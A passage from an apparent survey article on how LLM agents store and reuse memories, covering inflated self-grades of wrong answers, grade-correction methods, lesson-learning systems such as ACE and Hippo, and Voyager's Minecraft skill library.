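$$\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0$$

where $n_i$ is how often the memory influences a later task. In words, wrong memories receive inflated grades on average, and the wrong memories with the most inflated grades have the most influence.

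There is good evidence that agents grade their own attempts too generously. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. On BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent turns questions into SQL database queries, the self-grader accepted 76% of wrong queries and 90% of correct ones, so a passing grade was only weak evidence that a query was correct. The exact rates for factual questions are less certain. In a separate analysis of Haiku's memory, 144 of the 300 stored answers were marked as correct, but only 15 of those 144 were correct. Haiku must therefore have passed at least 45% of the wrong answers in that store, which doesn't fit the figure of 31%.

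The condition on influence is less surprising. A wrong memory has $U_i = 0$, so its bias equals its grade. Any system that retrieves highly graded memories more often will therefore meet the condition by design, and the important question is how much harm results.

### How inflated grades increase the influence of mistakes

Asadolahi and colleagues define a memory's influence as the chance that the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much the agent then trusts it. Inflation can act through either factor.

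For the *retrieval channel*, they assume that the agent retrieves memories by grade alone, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r_i/T}$, where $r_i$ is the grade of memory $i$. A lower temperature $T$ makes retrieval favour high grades more strongly. They compare a store with accurate grades (0 for every wrong memory and 1 for every correct one) with one in which every wrong memory has the inflated grade $b$.

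Suppose there are 20 wrong memories and 80 correct ones, with $b = 0.8$ and $T = 0.5$. A correct memory has weight $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$. With honest grades, a wrong memory has weight $e^0 = 1$, so the wrong memories' share of retrieval is

$$\frac{20}{20 + 80 \times 7.39} \approx 3.3\%$$

With inflated grades, each wrong memory has weight $e^{0.8/0.5} = e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, and the share becomes

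$$\frac{20 \times 4.95}{20 \times 4.95 + 80 \times 7.39} \approx 14.4\%$$

Inflation has multiplied the share by about 4.4. For $W$ wrong and $C$ correct memories, the general factor is

$$A = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + C e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + C e^{1/T}} \le e^{b/T}$$

The upper limit in this example is 4.95.

The factor can make the harm look larger than it is, because it compares inflated grades with perfect ones. If retrieval ignored grades, wrong memories would make up 20% of retrievals, the same as their share of the store. With inflated grades, they make up 14.4%. Even if every wrong memory had a perfect grade of 1, that share would rise only to 20%. Under these assumptions, inflation can cancel the benefit of grading but can't make retrieval worse than it would be without grades.

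The wrong memories' share can also stay small when the factor is large. At a temperature of 0.1, the factor in the example rises to about 2,900, but the share after inflation is only 3.3%, because honest grades would have excluded the wrong memories almost completely. The formula gives every correct memory a grade of 1. In a real memory, some correct answers receive low grades and some wrong answers receive the highest, so the problem could be worse. The formula also leaves out similarity to the new task, which most systems use.

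The *trust channel* applies when retrieval ignores the grade but the agent can see it. If an agent gives a memory marked as wrong a weight of $w(0)$, and one with grade $b$ a higher weight $w(b)$, inflation multiplies the influence of each wrong memory by

$$\frac{w(b)}{w(0)}$$

This increase is in the wrong memories' total influence. Their share of all influence grows by less. Suppose an agent has 20 wrong and 80 correct memories, all equally likely to be retrieved, and a failing grade gives a memory a weight of 1 and a passing grade a weight of 4. If the correct memories all pass and the wrong ones go from all failing to all passing, each wrong memory's influence grows fourfold, but their combined share grows from 5.9% to 20%, a factor of 3.4. The theorem also assumes that the agent gives more weight to highly graded memories. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does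 this, and by how much.

### Does the error build up over time?

Both calculations compare fixed stores of memories. To argue that errors accumulate, Asadolahi and colleagues use another model, in which wrong memories lead to wrong answers, some of which enter the memory with passing grades. If the agent's error rate is $e$, and the grader accepts a share $\ell$ of wrong answers and a share $s$ of correct ones, then the share of wrong answers among those it accepts is

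$$\frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

On BIRD, the agent's error rate was 32% when none of the retrieved memories were wrong answers that had passed grading, and 61% when all of them were. With $e = 0.32$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$, the formula predicts 28%, or 45% if the error rate is allowed to rise with the share of bad memories. The actual figure was 42%, which Asadolahi and colleagues take as confirmation that the errors compound.

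The same formula suggests that a lenient grader and a hard benchmark are enough to produce the observed figure, without any feedback through memory. An agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same grader had marked its answers, at the same acceptance rates, about 43% of the accepted ones would have been wrong.

The rise from 32% to 61% is also hard to interpret, because a question that resembles earlier failures is likely to be difficult for the same reasons, such as a confusing database. Asadolahi and colleagues found the same pattern within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the levels are too broad to rule it out.

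### Why a second judge may repeat the error

One remedy is to have another model regrade the memory. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that the second grader's grades must track the truth and that its errors must not be correlated with the self-grade bias. They call this the Error-Independence Assumption. If an agent reads 03/04/2025 as 4 March, a second model that also assumes American date order will approve the result. Finding a date such as 25/04/2025 in the file, which must be day-first, would expose the mistake because that evidence doesn't depend on either model's assumptions.

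Researchers tested several graders on Claude Haiku 4.5's stored answers to factual questions. Before any correction, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth was 0.22.

| Second grader | Correlation of its errors with the bias | Correlation of its grades with the truth | Stored grades' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, by agreement among repeated answers | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
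| Haiku, as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved documents | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Repeated answers had nearly independent errors but contained little information about the truth. GPT-5.4's answers were more informative but tended to be wrong on the same questions as Haiku's. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Only the document check did well on both informativeness and independence of errors.

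The argument for independence has a mathematical form. Let the second grader's error be $\nu = \beta b + \eta$, where $\beta$ measures how far it repeats the self-grade bias and $\eta$ is unrelated error. Write $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance of the original bias and $\sigma_\eta^2$ for that of the unrelated error. Moving each stored grade a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the second grader's score leaves a bias whose variance is

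$$\sigma_b^2\,(1-\alpha+\alpha\beta)^2 + \sigma_\eta^2\,\alpha^2$$

If $\beta = 1$, the second grader reproduces the whole bias and the correction only adds noise. If $\beta = 0$ and there is no unrelated error, a full step removes the bias entirely.

The formula from Asadolahi and colleagues requires only that errors be partly independent, although they call independence a necessary condition. For any $\beta$ below 1, a small enough step reduces the variance, so a grader that shares part of the bias can still help a little, as GPT-5.4 did. The experiment can't show how much of the document check's advantage comes from independence, because that check was also far more accurate than every other grader.

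Adding more judges has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

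independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Kohli didn't test agent memories, and many of the questions were ones on which people disagree, but the formula applies to any panel whose members make the same mistakes.

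Lowering all the grades by a fixed amount or rescaling them doesn't help either, because two memories with the same grade will still have equal grades afterwards, even if one is right and the other wrong. Telling them apart requires evidence about each one.

### Correcting the grades on BIRD

LUCID, the correction method of Asadolahi and colleagues, looks for such evidence without an answer key. On BIRD it flags a stored query for any of three reasons:

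- The query produces an error, runs out of time, or gives different results when repeated.
- It returns nothing, or only blank values, for a question that should have an answer.
- It searches for a name or similar text that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old case.

LUCID then demotes the memory, changing its grade from correct to wrong. It keeps the query, so the agent can still consult it as an example of a mistake. The checks miss many wrong queries, but about 90% of the queries they flag are wrong, compared with 46% of all stored queries. If $g$ is the benefit of demoting a wrong memory and $h$ the harm of demoting a correct one, demotion helps on average when the share of flagged memories that are wrong exceeds $h/(g+h)$, which is 50% if $g = h$.

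The experiment ran all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set in two different orders. The agents shared the same model and prompts, and those with memory retrieved the four most similar past cases. Retrieval ignored the grades, so the retrieval formula does not apply, and inflated grades could do harm only if the agents trusted them.

| Agent | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
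| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory still beat no memory by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions, even though 42% of the queries it stored as correct were wrong. The wrong queries may have contained useful parts, such as the right table names, but the experiment did not test this. Correcting the grades raised the advantage over no memory to 4.5 points. LUCID beat self-graded memory by 1.9 points in one order (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and by 3.9 points in the other (2.1 to 5.6).

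Because the two memory agents differed only in their stored grades, this is much better evidence that inflated grades cause harm than the observed link between bad memories and errors. But two task orders on one benchmark are a small sample, and no agent had perfectly graded memories, so the remaining harm from bad grades is unknown. The experiment also didn't test an agent that used LUCID's checks before answering. Such an agent could rewrite its query when it detected an empty result or a suspicious name, which might help as much as correcting the grade for later tasks.

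## Carrying lessons from one task to the next

Remembering which desk had the lamp on it helps an agent only in that bedroom. To do better on new tasks, an agent has to turn its trajectories into lessons. It can learn from its failures, its successes or both. It can keep a whole trajectory, extract a routine from it, or reduce it to an abstract rule. It can add each new lesson as a separate entry or rewrite everything it has stored. Before a task, it can read a few entries or all of them. Some combinations of these choices have made agents perform worse than they would have with no notes.

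### Rules from failed attempts

Early work tried to draw general rules from Reflexion's notes on single tasks. *METAREFLECTION* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 build a list of instructions from its failures on training tasks. The list starts empty. The agent attempts four tasks and writes a reflection on each one it fails. A model reads these reflections and the current list, then proposes a new list that either adds an instruction or merges several into a broader one. The software then runs the agent with the new list on the same four tasks and a small random sample of others. If the results don't improve, it goes back to the old list. The finished list becomes part of the prompt for every later task.

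One instruction from HotPotQA was to include a person's profession when searching for them. If a later reflection recommends adding the release date when searching for a film, the model may merge the two into advice to add relevant details to any search. Gupta and colleagues point out that such advice can be too vague for a weaker model to apply. This is one reason for the check, although a check on fewer than ten tasks will miss many losses. The method's accuracy was 4% to 16.82% higher than that of GPT-4 alone on tasks that included logic puzzles and finding security flaws in cloud configuration files. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

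ExpeL, another system from 2024, also stores general insights. According to *Hippo*, ExpeL can revise or remove them later, so an early mistake need not stay in memory permanently.

### Successful routines and general strategies

Agent Workflow Memory learns only from attempts that a language-model evaluator judges successful. A model identifies routines that recur in these attempts, such as the steps for finding an old order on a shopping site. The system stores each routine as a workflow for the agent to read before later tasks.

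Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, used both. Before each task, their software finds the most similar past experiences and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. After the task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. It then writes several lessons, drawing strategies that worked from a success and mistakes to avoid from a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The software adds the new lessons to the store and never merges or deletes any.

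They tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The comparison included Synapse, which stores raw trajectories. The figures are success rates:

| Model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
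| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank scored highest in every row, beating the no-memory baseline by about 5 to 8 points, even though its judge was often wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, the judge was right 72.7% of the time, so ReasoningBank stored more than a quarter of the attempts there with the wrong label.

A later test found much smaller gains. Hippo's developers reran both methods on WebArena with four newer models and supplied the official verdicts and reference answers while the agents built their memories, so bad labels can't explain the results. ReasoningBank beat agents without memory by only 0.2 to 1.5 points, and Agent Workflow Memory scored slightly below them with all four models. The two tests covered slightly different sets of websites. A rival team also may not get the best out of a method, which is a reason to treat Hippo's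 own results, described below, with some caution until other teams repeat them.

### A text that the agent keeps editing

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) describes an agent that maintains a single document of strategies and code snippets. The agent reads the document before each task and updates it afterwards, without needing to see the correct answers. In the version that other researchers usually test, a model rewrites the whole document at every update.

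In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. After 60 updates, the document contained 18,282 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model compressed the document to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no document. They call this *context collapse*. This is one episode from one run, and Dynamic Cheatsheet still improved on the plain agent over the whole benchmark. But nothing in the method prevents a collapse, because the model can discard everything in the document at any update.

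Their own method, ACE, removes that chance by never asking a model to rewrite the document. The document, which they call a playbook, consists of separate short entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped and misled the agent. One copy of the model attempts the task and marks which entries were useful. A second copy extracts lessons from the trajectory, sometimes over several rounds. A third turns the lessons into new entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook. The code also removes near-duplicates by comparing the entries' meanings.

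The table gives average scores for agents that used DeepSeek-V3.1 and learned while working through the test tasks. The AppWorld scores combine two measures of success at two levels of difficulty, and the finance scores combine two sets of questions about company reports.

| Agent | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, no correct answers | 51.9% | 65.4% |
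| ACE, no correct answers | 56.1% | 72.9% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with correct answers | not tested | 71.8% |
| ACE, with correct answers | not tested | 76.6% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report a main AppWorld result of 59.5% for ACE, from an agent that started with a playbook from earlier training tasks. When the agent started with an empty playbook, it led Dynamic Cheatsheet by about 4 points instead of 8.

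On AppWorld, an agent can learn a good deal without being given correct answers, because its code either runs or fails. The finance questions give no such signal, and a better way of storing lessons evidently can't make up for not knowing which attempts were right. Without correct answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered the average finance score by 3.7 points, and ACE lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on one of the two question sets but raised it by 11 on the other.

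A playbook can become long, and the agent reads it on every task, but model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%. Some tasks may not need a long playbook. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that a single reusable rule may be enough for the Game of 24.

### Is a lesson better than the experience it came from?

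Workflows, strategies and playbooks are all summaries, and a summary leaves things out. The obvious comparison is with an agent that reads the original trajectories. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, ran this test on ALFWorld, the simulated homes from the Reflexion experiments, and loaded the entire memory into the context each time:

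| Model | No memory | All trajectories | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |

The trajectories did much better. The results on AppWorld were closer, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE scored highest, at 74% compared with 66% for all the trajectories.

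This seems to contradict the WebArena results, where stored trajectories helped by less than 2 points. Differences in set-up probably explain this. ALFWorld trajectories are short and the tasks fall into only six types, so an agent that can see the whole collection will nearly always have a close match. Trajectories from real web pages are much longer and contain more irrelevant material. Trajectories also accumulate without limit, so an agent that works for months can't keep reading all of them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need abstraction, but they argue that current models do it badly.

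### How a store of lessons gets worse

The stronger evidence for that complaint comes from following a memory over many updates. An agent using Agent Workflow Memory on WebShop succeeded 64% of the time after learning from 8 examples but 20% of the time after learning from 128, no better than without memory.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then used ARC-AGI puzzles to test a case where the experience could not be at fault. In these puzzles, the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of them without memory. The researchers showed it the same 19 one at a time with their correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only just over half of them with the lessons in its context. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set of solutions at once, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the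 same in both cases, so the damage came from the repeated updates.

They repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Some drop from 58.5% is expected because they had chosen puzzles that the model could solve without memory, but that choice doesn't explain the further fall between the first and tenth rounds.

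More capable models do not escape the problem. In another experiment, a general-purpose coding agent managed its own memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best score is normal, because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly luck. The comparison with no memory is more informative. Three of the four agents finished level with or below their scores without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept 8 of the 18 points it had gained.

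To find out which part of an update does the harm, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and change while it wrote its lessons:

| How the memory changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model may rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| It may only add lessons | 50.0% |
| It may add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It may only add lessons and can't see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
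| No lessons, only the raw trajectories | 76.6% |

In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' results, banning rewriting gained 7 points and hiding the earlier lessons from the model gained another 20, even though they call rewriting the most damaging single step. A model that sees its old lessons while writing new ones apparently repeats their mistakes. Allowing deletion also gained 14 points, so performance can suffer from keeping lessons as well as from losing them.

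The lessons went wrong in several ways. Models merged puzzles of different types into one lesson, especially when they had to summarise after every batch. They also left out the conditions under which advice held. In ALFWorld, lessons about moving an object misled the agent on tasks where it also had to clean the object first. When the experience covered only one type of puzzle, the lessons fitted those exact puzzles and failed on simple variations. On WebShop, deleting a single workflow that encouraged the agent to keep clicking through to the next page instead of buying raised the success rate.

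### Lessons that are too broad, out of date or wrong

An agent can also leave out a condition when it first writes a lesson, as in the earlier example "dates at this company put the day first". If an American supplier later sends a delivery list in which 04/07/2025 means 7 April, the date-format agent follows its lesson and records 4 July. Both are valid dates, so the script runs without an error.

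Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* that a useful lesson can lower an agent's average score when it is applied too broadly. A coding agent learned a short rule for repairing programs that failed in boundary cases, and the rule passed tests on tasks of that kind. Without the rule, the agent averaged 0.775 over nine kinds of repair. The average fell to 0.713 when the software supplied the rule for every task, and rose to 0.816 when it supplied the rule only for boundary tasks. The rule was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from which tasks it was used on. The benchmark labels each task with its kind, but an agent in ordinary use would have to work that out for itself.

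Lessons can also become outdated. Suppose the American supplier switches to day-first dates in June, and the agent adds a lesson about the change. If the agent never edits or deletes old lessons, it now has two contradictory ones about the same supplier, and a similarity search will probably retrieve both.

One early remedy was to let memories fade. Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, borrowed the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, in which the retention of an item after time $\tau$ is

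$$R = e^{-\tau/S}$$

where $S$ is the item's strength, a measure of its importance and complexity. The software discards an item when $R$ falls below a threshold. If $S$ is 30 days, for example, retention is 37% after 30 days and 5% after 90. But age is a poor guide to whether a lesson still holds. The supplier's change makes a lesson from May wrong within weeks, while a correct lesson about the annual accounts might fade before the agent needs it again. Liang and colleagues reported large gains on several benchmarks in 2024, but for a system that also included a checking agent and written reflections, so the gains do not show that forgetting helped.

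Some lessons are wrong from the start. Asadolahi and colleagues found that an agent may store a bad answer with an inflated grade and later trust it as a precedent. A correct answer can also produce a misleading lesson. In an early version of Hippo, the agent had to list the code repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. The user had none, so the expected answer was "N/A". The lesson stored in memory was to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three similar tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A", although the correct answers were actual repositories. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

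### Comparing attempts and stating when a lesson applies

Hippo, published in October 2026, tries to prevent these errors before a lesson reaches the memory. The agent attempts each task eight times with the same model and retrieved lesson. A judge then sorts the attempts into failures, real successes and lucky successes, such as when the agent gave up early and left its answer blank but the expected answer was "N/A". The agent writes a reflection on every failure and lucky success. If all eight attempts were real successes, the memory doesn't change.

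Otherwise, a model compares the attempts and writes one candidate lesson. If most attempts succeeded, the lesson warns against mistakes made in the failed ones. If only a few succeeded, it describes what set them apart. The model then looks up similar lessons in the memory and discards the candidate if it is a duplicate. It never edits a lesson in place, but if the candidate overlaps or conflicts with an old lesson, the model can delete the old one and add a new one that specifies when each piece of advice applies.

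The same procedure would repair the date lesson. When some attempts at the American file read the dates correctly and others don't, the comparison shows that the successful ones checked where the file came from. The model then deletes the old lesson and adds this one:

> This lesson applies to spreadsheets with dates such as 04/07/2025. Files from the British office put the day first. For any other file, look for a date whose first or second number is above 12. That number must be the day. If there is no such date, check the sender's format before converting.

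In a similar real case from Hippo, the task was to find the customer with the most completed orders in an online shop. The advice in some reflections was to add up a report of all orders, and in others it was to count only orders marked as complete. The new lesson included both methods, with a note that the report is suitable only when orders of every status count. The next task was to find the customer with the second-most completed orders, and the agent succeeded in all eight attempts, compared with two of eight without memory.

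Before a new task, the software shortlists the five most similar lessons in memory, and the model chooses one or none. When the memory contained a lesson from the same kind of task, the model chose such a lesson 75.2% of the time from the shortlist, compared with 47.8% when it chose from the entire memory. When the memory contained no such lesson, the model still chose a lesson from another kind of task from the shortlist in 38% of cases.

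With four current models, Hippo raised average success on WebArena by 7 to 9 points, from 64.2% to 72.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers also tested different ways of writing and updating lessons with that model:

| Method | WebArena success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Separate summary of each attempt, add only | 61.3% |
| Comparison of attempts, add only | 70.1% |
| Comparison of attempts, repeated rewriting | 54.6% |
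| Comparison of attempts, add and delete (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Comparing the attempts helped most, adding nearly 9 points. Free rewriting took away more than that, which agrees with what Zhang, Lin and colleagues found on different tasks. Stating conditions and deleting old lessons added less than 3 points here.

Deleting lessons mattered more over a long run. The developers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 programming tasks and regularly tested it on the first 50 and on 50 unseen tasks. Agents that only accumulated lessons, using Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank, improved at first and then fell below the agent with no memory on both sets. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, 24 and 22 points more than the better of the other two methods. It was storing 83 lessons by then, while ReasoningBank had 665. A version of Hippo that could add lessons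 but not delete them solved 72% and 66%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because this was a single sequence of tasks and the 14-point gap between the two versions of Hippo on the early tasks amounts to seven tasks.

The same experiments offer some evidence on whether to learn from failures. The developers grouped WebArena tasks by the source of the lesson that the agent had read:

| Attempts behind the lesson | Tasks that used such a lesson | Average gain |
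|---|---|---|
| All failed | 183 | 3.3 points |
| Most failed | 140 | 13.0 points |
| Half failed | 24 | 55.8 points |
| Most succeeded | 124 | 23.0 points |

Lessons from a mix of successes and failures were much more useful than lessons from failures alone. But the groups also differ in difficulty, because a task on which all eight attempts fail probably resembles other hard tasks. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to the lessons themselves.

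Hippo's model use cost $2.17 per task, compared with $1.93 for the agent without memory, but both figures cover eight attempts. Someone who would otherwise run the agent once would pay about nine times as much to use Hippo. On four of the websites, the agent without memory solved 73.6% of tasks in at least one of its eight attempts, slightly more than Hippo's average success rate of 71.8% per attempt. To benefit from retrying, though, a user needs some way to recognise the successful attempt.

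WebArena also suits this kind of memory unusually well. Its tasks come from templates, and the agents worked through them in numerical order, so close variants often followed one another. Hippo's judge also had access to the reference answers, and its diagnoses sometimes revealed what those answers required. For instance, after eight failed attempts to add up a customer's spending on food, the agent learned to include a share of the shipping charges. With that lesson, it went from no successes to eight out of eight on one later task but did not improve on another.

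The results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, are more convincing because the judge was given only the reported problem, the agent's trajectory and its proposed fix, without the correct solution or the test results. Hippo still raised the success rate by 7 to 8 points with each of the four models.

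## Building and reusing a library of skills

An agent that has only a written lesson on how to do something still has to work through the steps each time. If it stores a working program instead, it can repeat the steps with a single call or use the program as part of a larger one. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known agent that stores programs this way.

Voyager plays Minecraft, a game without a fixed goal in which players collect materials and make tools from them. Better tools let players mine new materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and diamonds require an iron pickaxe. Voyager reads a text description of the player's surroundings and inventory, without seeing the screen. It controls the player through JavaScript programs written by a frozen GPT-4.

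### One skill from start to finish

One program in the library, smeltFiveRawIron, turns raw iron into ingots. Wang and colleagues print the finished program but not the attempts that led to it, so this example applies their general procedure to a plausible starting point, where the player has raw iron, coal and cobblestone but no furnace.

The *automatic curriculum* chooses the task. GPT-4 reads the player's state and the lists of completed and failed tasks, then proposes a new task that isn't too hard, in this case smelting five raw iron. Its instructions rule out building and planting tasks because the text description often isn't enough to check whether the player has completed them.

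The software then searches the library. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a short suggestion for how to do the task. The software turns this suggestion and any feedback from the game into an *embedding* (a list of numbers used to match texts by meaning) and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In this example, one would be craftFurnace, which the agent learned earlier. In a test on 309 examples, the right skill ranked first 80% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time.

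GPT-4 now writes a program. Its context includes the five skills and basic functions such as mineBlock and placeItem. The software runs the program and returns feedback from the game about problems such as missing materials, along with any code errors from the JavaScript interpreter. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", received an error message saying that no such item exists, and made a wooden axe instead.

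A second copy of GPT-4, the *critic*, checks the player's new state against the task to decide whether the program succeeded. Here, five iron ingots in the inventory would count as success. If the critic rejects the result, it explains what is missing, and the first copy revises the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system adds the task to its list of failures and the curriculum proposes another, though it can return to the failed task later.

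Once the critic accepts a program, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and the software stores the program under the description's embedding. In outline, the stored skill is:

```text
smeltFiveRawIron:
    if the player has no furnace:
        craftFurnace()            (an earlier skill)
    look for an empty space next to the player
    if there is none:
        report this and stop
    place the furnace in the space
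    smelt five raw iron, with coal as fuel
    report success
```

The call to craftFurnace is an example of *composition*, building new skills out of old ones. GPT-4 didn't have to write new code for making a furnace. A later program for an iron pickaxe could call smeltFiveRawIron in the same way, and would then depend on craftFurnace without calling it directly.

### Voyager's results

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, each for 160 iterations (rounds of writing and running code). The agent obtained 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. They also adapted several other agents that had not been designed for Minecraft. AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into smaller ones, obtained 11, 22 and 25 items. Reflexion obtained five items in each run.

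The next table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material. Every agent had three runs.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

In its best-known result, Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT. It was still 13 times as fast without its skill library, so the library can't be the main reason. The library made no clear difference for wooden or stone tools. Iron tools took eight fewer iterations with the library (21 ± 7, compared with 29 ± 11 without it), but individual runs varied by about as much. The difference for diamond tools comes from one successful run.

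A second experiment, which tested whether old skills help with new tasks, provides better evidence for the library. The researchers emptied the player's inventory, moved the player to a new world and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before, with a limit of 50 iterations. Each cell gives the number of successes in three attempts and, in brackets, the average number of iterations for the successful ones.

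| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| Voyager without the library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |

Voyager's skill library reduced the number of iterations it needed on all four tasks, by between 22% and 47%. A reduction this consistent is unlikely to be chance, even with only three attempts per task. But Voyager succeeded almost as often without the library (11 of 12 attempts) as with it (12 of 12).

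AutoGPT gained more successes, going from none to four out of twelve when it used Voyager's library, so the skills were useful to an agent that had not written them. But an agent needs more than the library, because AutoGPT with it did far worse than Voyager without it. In this experiment GPT-4 split the task into smaller goals for both agents, so Voyager's curriculum doesn't explain the gap. One remaining difference is Voyager's critic, since AutoGPT treated a goal as complete whenever its code ran without an error, even if the player had obtained nothing.

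The results also depend on the model. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and changed the prompts only as much as the system needed to run. Voyager then took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one. It made an iron pickaxe within the limit of 30 iterations in two of three runs. They suggest that the original prompts suited GPT-4 and that prompts written for GPT-4o might bring its results up to GPT-4's.

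### What the curriculum and critic contributed

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager one at a time and counted the items it found. Replacing the curriculum with tasks in a random order reduced the count by 93%, which would leave about four items. The random tasks came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained. Many of them are impossible for a player who has just started, however good its memory is, because they require other items first. Mining diamonds, for example, requires a pickaxe.

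Removing the critic reduced the count by 73%, to roughly 17 items. Part of that loss was wasted time, because without a critic the system ran four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked, and so got through only 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how much harm comes from accepting bad programs.

Writing the code with GPT-3.5 was also very damaging, as the agent found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4. The paper gives no percentage for the library, but it reports that the agent without one kept up at first and then found few new items later in the run. This fits the table of tools, in which the library began to help only at iron. Early programs are short enough to write from scratch, and a library becomes useful once tasks share many steps with earlier ones.

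The curriculum chooses tasks and the critic checks them, so together they determine what enters the library. The curriculum tends to propose tasks just beyond what the agent can already do, so each new skill can call earlier ones. An office agent usually can't choose its tasks this way. Its users send them as they come up, so the skills it stores may have little in common.

### Skills as folders

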